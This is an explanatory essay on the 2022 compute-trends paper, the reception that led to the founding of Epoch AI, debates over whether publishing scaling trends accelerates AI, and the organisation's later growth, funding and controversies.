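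The match with GPT-4 is weak evidence because OpenAI has not published the model's training compute. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to filling gaps in its database, uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, based on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time. Such estimates can be wrong by a factor of about 31 in either direction. For GPT-4, that gives a range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which includes all three predictions. Grok 4 is a better test because the predictions have had five years to diverge. Its compute would have to be about 170 times higher than Epoch AI's estimate to fit OpenAI's old trend, or about 22 times lower to fit the large-scale trend.

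## Reception of the paper and the founding of Epoch

The dataset behind "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" began as a list of model sizes. In 2021 Sevilla, then a doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen, and Villalobos were recording the parameter counts of notable machine learning systems. They had collected over a hundred and asked online for help with more. One reader replied that parameter counts were misleading for models like the Switch Transformer, which uses only a small part of its network on each input, and suggested plotting compute instead.

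That June, Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published the parameter counts of 139 systems in *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021). They had chosen parameters partly because papers usually give the count or enough detail to calculate it. They already hoped to add compute, and they offered $5 for each correction or new system, up to a total of $600. They thanked the Spanish branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, for giving such projects a place to start. Girish Sastry, who had extended OpenAI's compute data back to 1959, advised them early on.

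The three found no change in the growth of model size around 2011 and 2012, when deep learning took off. They took this as weak evidence that deep learning had continued an existing trend. Model sizes had doubled roughly every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until language models started growing much faster between 2016 and 2018. The compute data later showed that growth in training compute sped up sharply around 2010. Both results can be right, because compute also depends on how much data a model trains on and how often it uses each parameter.

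Sevilla then called for volunteers on the Effective Altruism Forum to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter what they found in a spreadsheet. Heim did part of the compute work during a summer fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and Ho, Besiroglu and Hobbhahn also joined. The dataset's suggested citation, dated 2021, lists Cerón, Matthew Burtell, Amogh Nanjajjar and the later paper's six authors.

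### Release and early reception

The six authors released the paper as a preprint on 11 February 2022 and posted summaries on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum in mid-February. Epoch did not exist yet. The paper carried the project name ML Progress and listed the authors' affiliations with five universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. The authors posted a revised version on 9 March. The paper appeared at the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks in July, after they had announced Epoch.

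Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run global trends, had an animated version of the data by March. That month the software news site InfoQ (2022) covered the paper, attributing it to researchers from Aberdeen, MIT and "several other institutions". InfoQ gave the doubling times for all three eras but left out the authors' doubts about whether the large-scale models were a separate category. It also reported a Twitter exchange in which someone asked for similar figures on inference, the computation needed to run a model after training. Heim replied that developers shared those numbers even less often than training compute.

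In April 2022, Sevilla discussed the paper on Towards Data Science's podcast, where the episode description introduced him as an independent researcher. The Economist used the group's work in "The blessings of scale", a June briefing on large AI models. The authors' data also reached an expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries.

By early 2023 Epoch had counted about 20 academic citations of the paper and 350,000 impressions of the Twitter thread announcing it. An impression means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so the second figure is a poor guide to how many people read the thread or the paper. Twenty citations in a year is respectable for a new paper, but it is little evidence that academics had made much use of it yet. The early audience seems to have been mostly forum readers, journalists and people who saw the charts. Citations grew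 later, and by June 2025 the paper was Epoch's most cited, according to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025).

The compute paper was the first work cited in Google's February 2023 announcement of its chatbot Bard, as the host of Hear This Idea pointed out that week in the episode *Jaime Sevilla on Trends in Machine Learning*.

Influence on policy is harder to trace to this one paper. In its *2023 Impact Report*, Epoch AI mentions consulting and collaborating with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The British department also discussed Epoch's research in a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. By then Epoch had published many other studies, and governments may have relied on those instead.

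The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, placed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In Daniel Filan's interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), Sevilla said he had "a big suspicion" that officials had looked at Epoch's data and picked a level that no model had reached but that companies might reach within a year or so, though he didn't know how they had chosen it. This is plausible, since officials needed to know roughly how much compute the largest models used. But they could have learned that from the companies, and a round power of ten is a natural choice.

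### The founding

The group held a retreat in Oxford in April 2022, and Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the organisation's founding to that month. Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) announced the organisation publicly on 27 June in *Announcing Epoch*, which introduced a team of seven: the paper's six authors and Eduardo Infante-Roldán, a software developer. Sevilla became director and Besiroglu associate director.

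The founders wanted to clarify when and how transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that would affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. They planned to collect data on trends in machine learning, as they had done for the compute paper, and to build quantitative forecasting models. They would use the trends to set the models' inputs, and use the models to identify which trends most needed study. They hoped that grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers would use the results.

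Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, acted as Epoch's fiscal sponsor, so Epoch could receive grants and operate without first setting up its own charity. Epoch planned to hire two to four people that summer, at salaries of $60,000 to $80,000. Its advisers were Tom Davidson, of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT. The announcement originally mentioned MIT among Epoch's collaborators, but the founders removed the mention because they did not have permission to use the university's name in a way that implied a partnership.

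Epoch's funding came from Open Philanthropy, which also worked with it on research. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $1,960,000 in June 2022. By early 2023 Epoch had 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees.

### How much did the paper contribute?

The announcement put the compute paper first among the group's past work. Epoch AI's later account of itself, *Making sense of AI*, says the volunteers founded Epoch "following the success of their 2022 paper" to do more of the same research. Sevilla's CV lists the paper as his notable contribution at Epoch, although he wrote it before Epoch existed.

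In two spoken accounts of how Epoch began, Sevilla gave the paper a smaller part and did not single it out. He told Filan that Epoch grew out of his frustration during his PhD at finding very little systematic work on AI trends beyond OpenAI's 2018 post. On Hear This Idea, he described collecting data as a side project that grew as it led to "a few publications" and other people asked to join. Open Philanthropy then offered him work on its own models of AI progress, along with some funding for his side projects.

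Sevilla's funding history fits this version. In June 2021 a Marie Curie grant, a European Union award for researchers, funded him. In the compute paper's acknowledgements, Sevilla and colleagues name Open Philanthropy as his funder. Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main backer, therefore knew his work by March 2022 at the latest, before most of the paper's press coverage. Its page on the $1.96 million grant doesn't mention the paper. The page describes Epoch's research in one sentence and lists the grant under potential risks from advanced AI.

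If the group decided to found Epoch in April, The Economist's briefing and the July conference came too late to influence the decision. But the response on the forums and Twitter, the Our World in Data chart and a little trade press could have encouraged the founders.

Epoch might well have been founded without the paper. The data project was a year old, several of the founders had been working together since 2021, and Sevilla had a funder. The paper probably had more effect on who founded Epoch and how large it was at the start. Of the nine people credited with the dataset, only the six who went on to write the paper became founders. They had shown that they could finish a substantial piece of research together and get people outside their circle to use it. That must have made a request for nearly $2 million easier to approve than the dataset alone would have, though Open Philanthropy has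 not published its reasoning in detail.

### Could publicising the trend speed it up?

Two days after the announcement, a commenter called ofer asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how Epoch decided what to study and how to present it. Good forecasts of transformative AI could be extremely useful, ofer wrote, but getting more people excited about scaling up models could be counterproductive. The commenter pointed to the title of The Economist's briefing, "The blessings of scale", but did not claim that the article had done harm.

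The concern was natural for Epoch's audience, because many people on the forum worried that AI could become dangerous before anyone knew how to control it. If they were right, a chart that led a company to build bigger models sooner would leave less time for safety research, even if the chart was accurate.

Sevilla replied by describing Epoch's publication policy. Any staff member could object to a planned paper or blog post, and the staff would then discuss it. If they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefit, they would not publish. If they couldn't agree, they would ask trusted partners for advice. Epoch shared some of its unpublished work privately, case by case.

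Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, asked how often this had happened. Sevilla remembered three in-depth discussions, none of which had led to a substantive change. He also recalled at least three cases in which the group had dropped a project or cut information from an article because it might draw attention to a sensitive topic. This suggests that the group exercised caution more when choosing projects and writing drafts than through the formal right to object. Sevilla had at first downvoted the question because he thought asking organisations about secret projects might force them to lie, but he decided he was overthinking it and withdrew the vote.

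Sevilla also disagreed with the worry itself. He wished more people in AI thought about how publications could do harm, but he believed the AI safety community had become too secretive. In his view, talking about scaling was unlikely to make the major companies invest much more, because they already had huge incentives to, while people working on safety would benefit from the best available estimates.

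The argument about the major companies is fairly convincing. They had spent millions of dollars on single training runs years before the paper came out, and they knew their own compute use far better than Epoch did. The argument is less convincing for investors, governments and smaller companies, who lacked this inside knowledge and were more likely to learn something from a public chart. Google found the paper useful enough to cite in an announcement, but the citation does not show that the paper changed what Google spent.

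When Filan raised the issue again in 2024, Sevilla conceded that understanding AI better helps people build it to some extent. He said that companies already knew much of what Epoch published, so its work was probably not critical to their progress. But he also agreed that Epoch might understand some trends better than the companies did, because it studied the whole field while they concentrated on details. This weakens his argument, since Epoch's research could help the companies more where it tells them something new. Sevilla said he was "very confused" about how fast AI ought to develop, and on some days thought that going faster might be better.

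In 2025 Sevilla took a more definite position on Epoch's role. He wrote that it was "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI would benefit society, and that it would take on projects that might speed AI up or slow it down, as long as their main purpose was to improve public understanding. Epoch AI now lists publishing openly among its commitments. The emphasis has shifted since 2022, when Sevilla answered the same concern by describing how staff could stop a publication.

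### The dataset and the organisation since 2022

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* traces the database to the 2022 paper, though it began with the parameter counts of 2021. The database passed 800 systems in 2023 and had more than 3,000 by September 2025. Anyone can download the data and reuse it with credit. Staff now search for new models every week and label each estimate with its uncertainty.

Epoch's funding also grew. In early 2023 it sought $6.07 million for two years, and Open Philanthropy later recommended a general grant of $6,922,565. Epoch also began selling research and advice to companies and governments. In *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (2024), a TIME profile of Sevilla, Will Henshall made the case for this kind of work through a comparison with climate change. He wrote that without such work, the world was planning for AI based on the guesses of pundits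 and chief executives.

One of the commercial projects damaged Epoch's reputation for independence. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, and was the only AI company with access to it. Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding to the mathematicians who wrote the problems only if they asked. Sevilla later called this a mistake and promised to disclose funders before releasing any future benchmark. He also acknowledged that OpenAI's special access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores.

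Some of the founders have since moved to other organizations. Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems might deceive the people overseeing them. Besiroglu and three other employees left to found Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating work with AI. Heim began working mainly at the research institute RAND, where he led work on compute and policy. Ho was still writing with Sevilla in January 2026, and Epoch AI's staff page lists Sevilla as chief executive.

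Epoch AI still tracks training compute, but its research now covers much more of the AI industry, including chips, spending and the capacity to run models for users. In June 2026 it reported that the record for computing capacity in a single AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.
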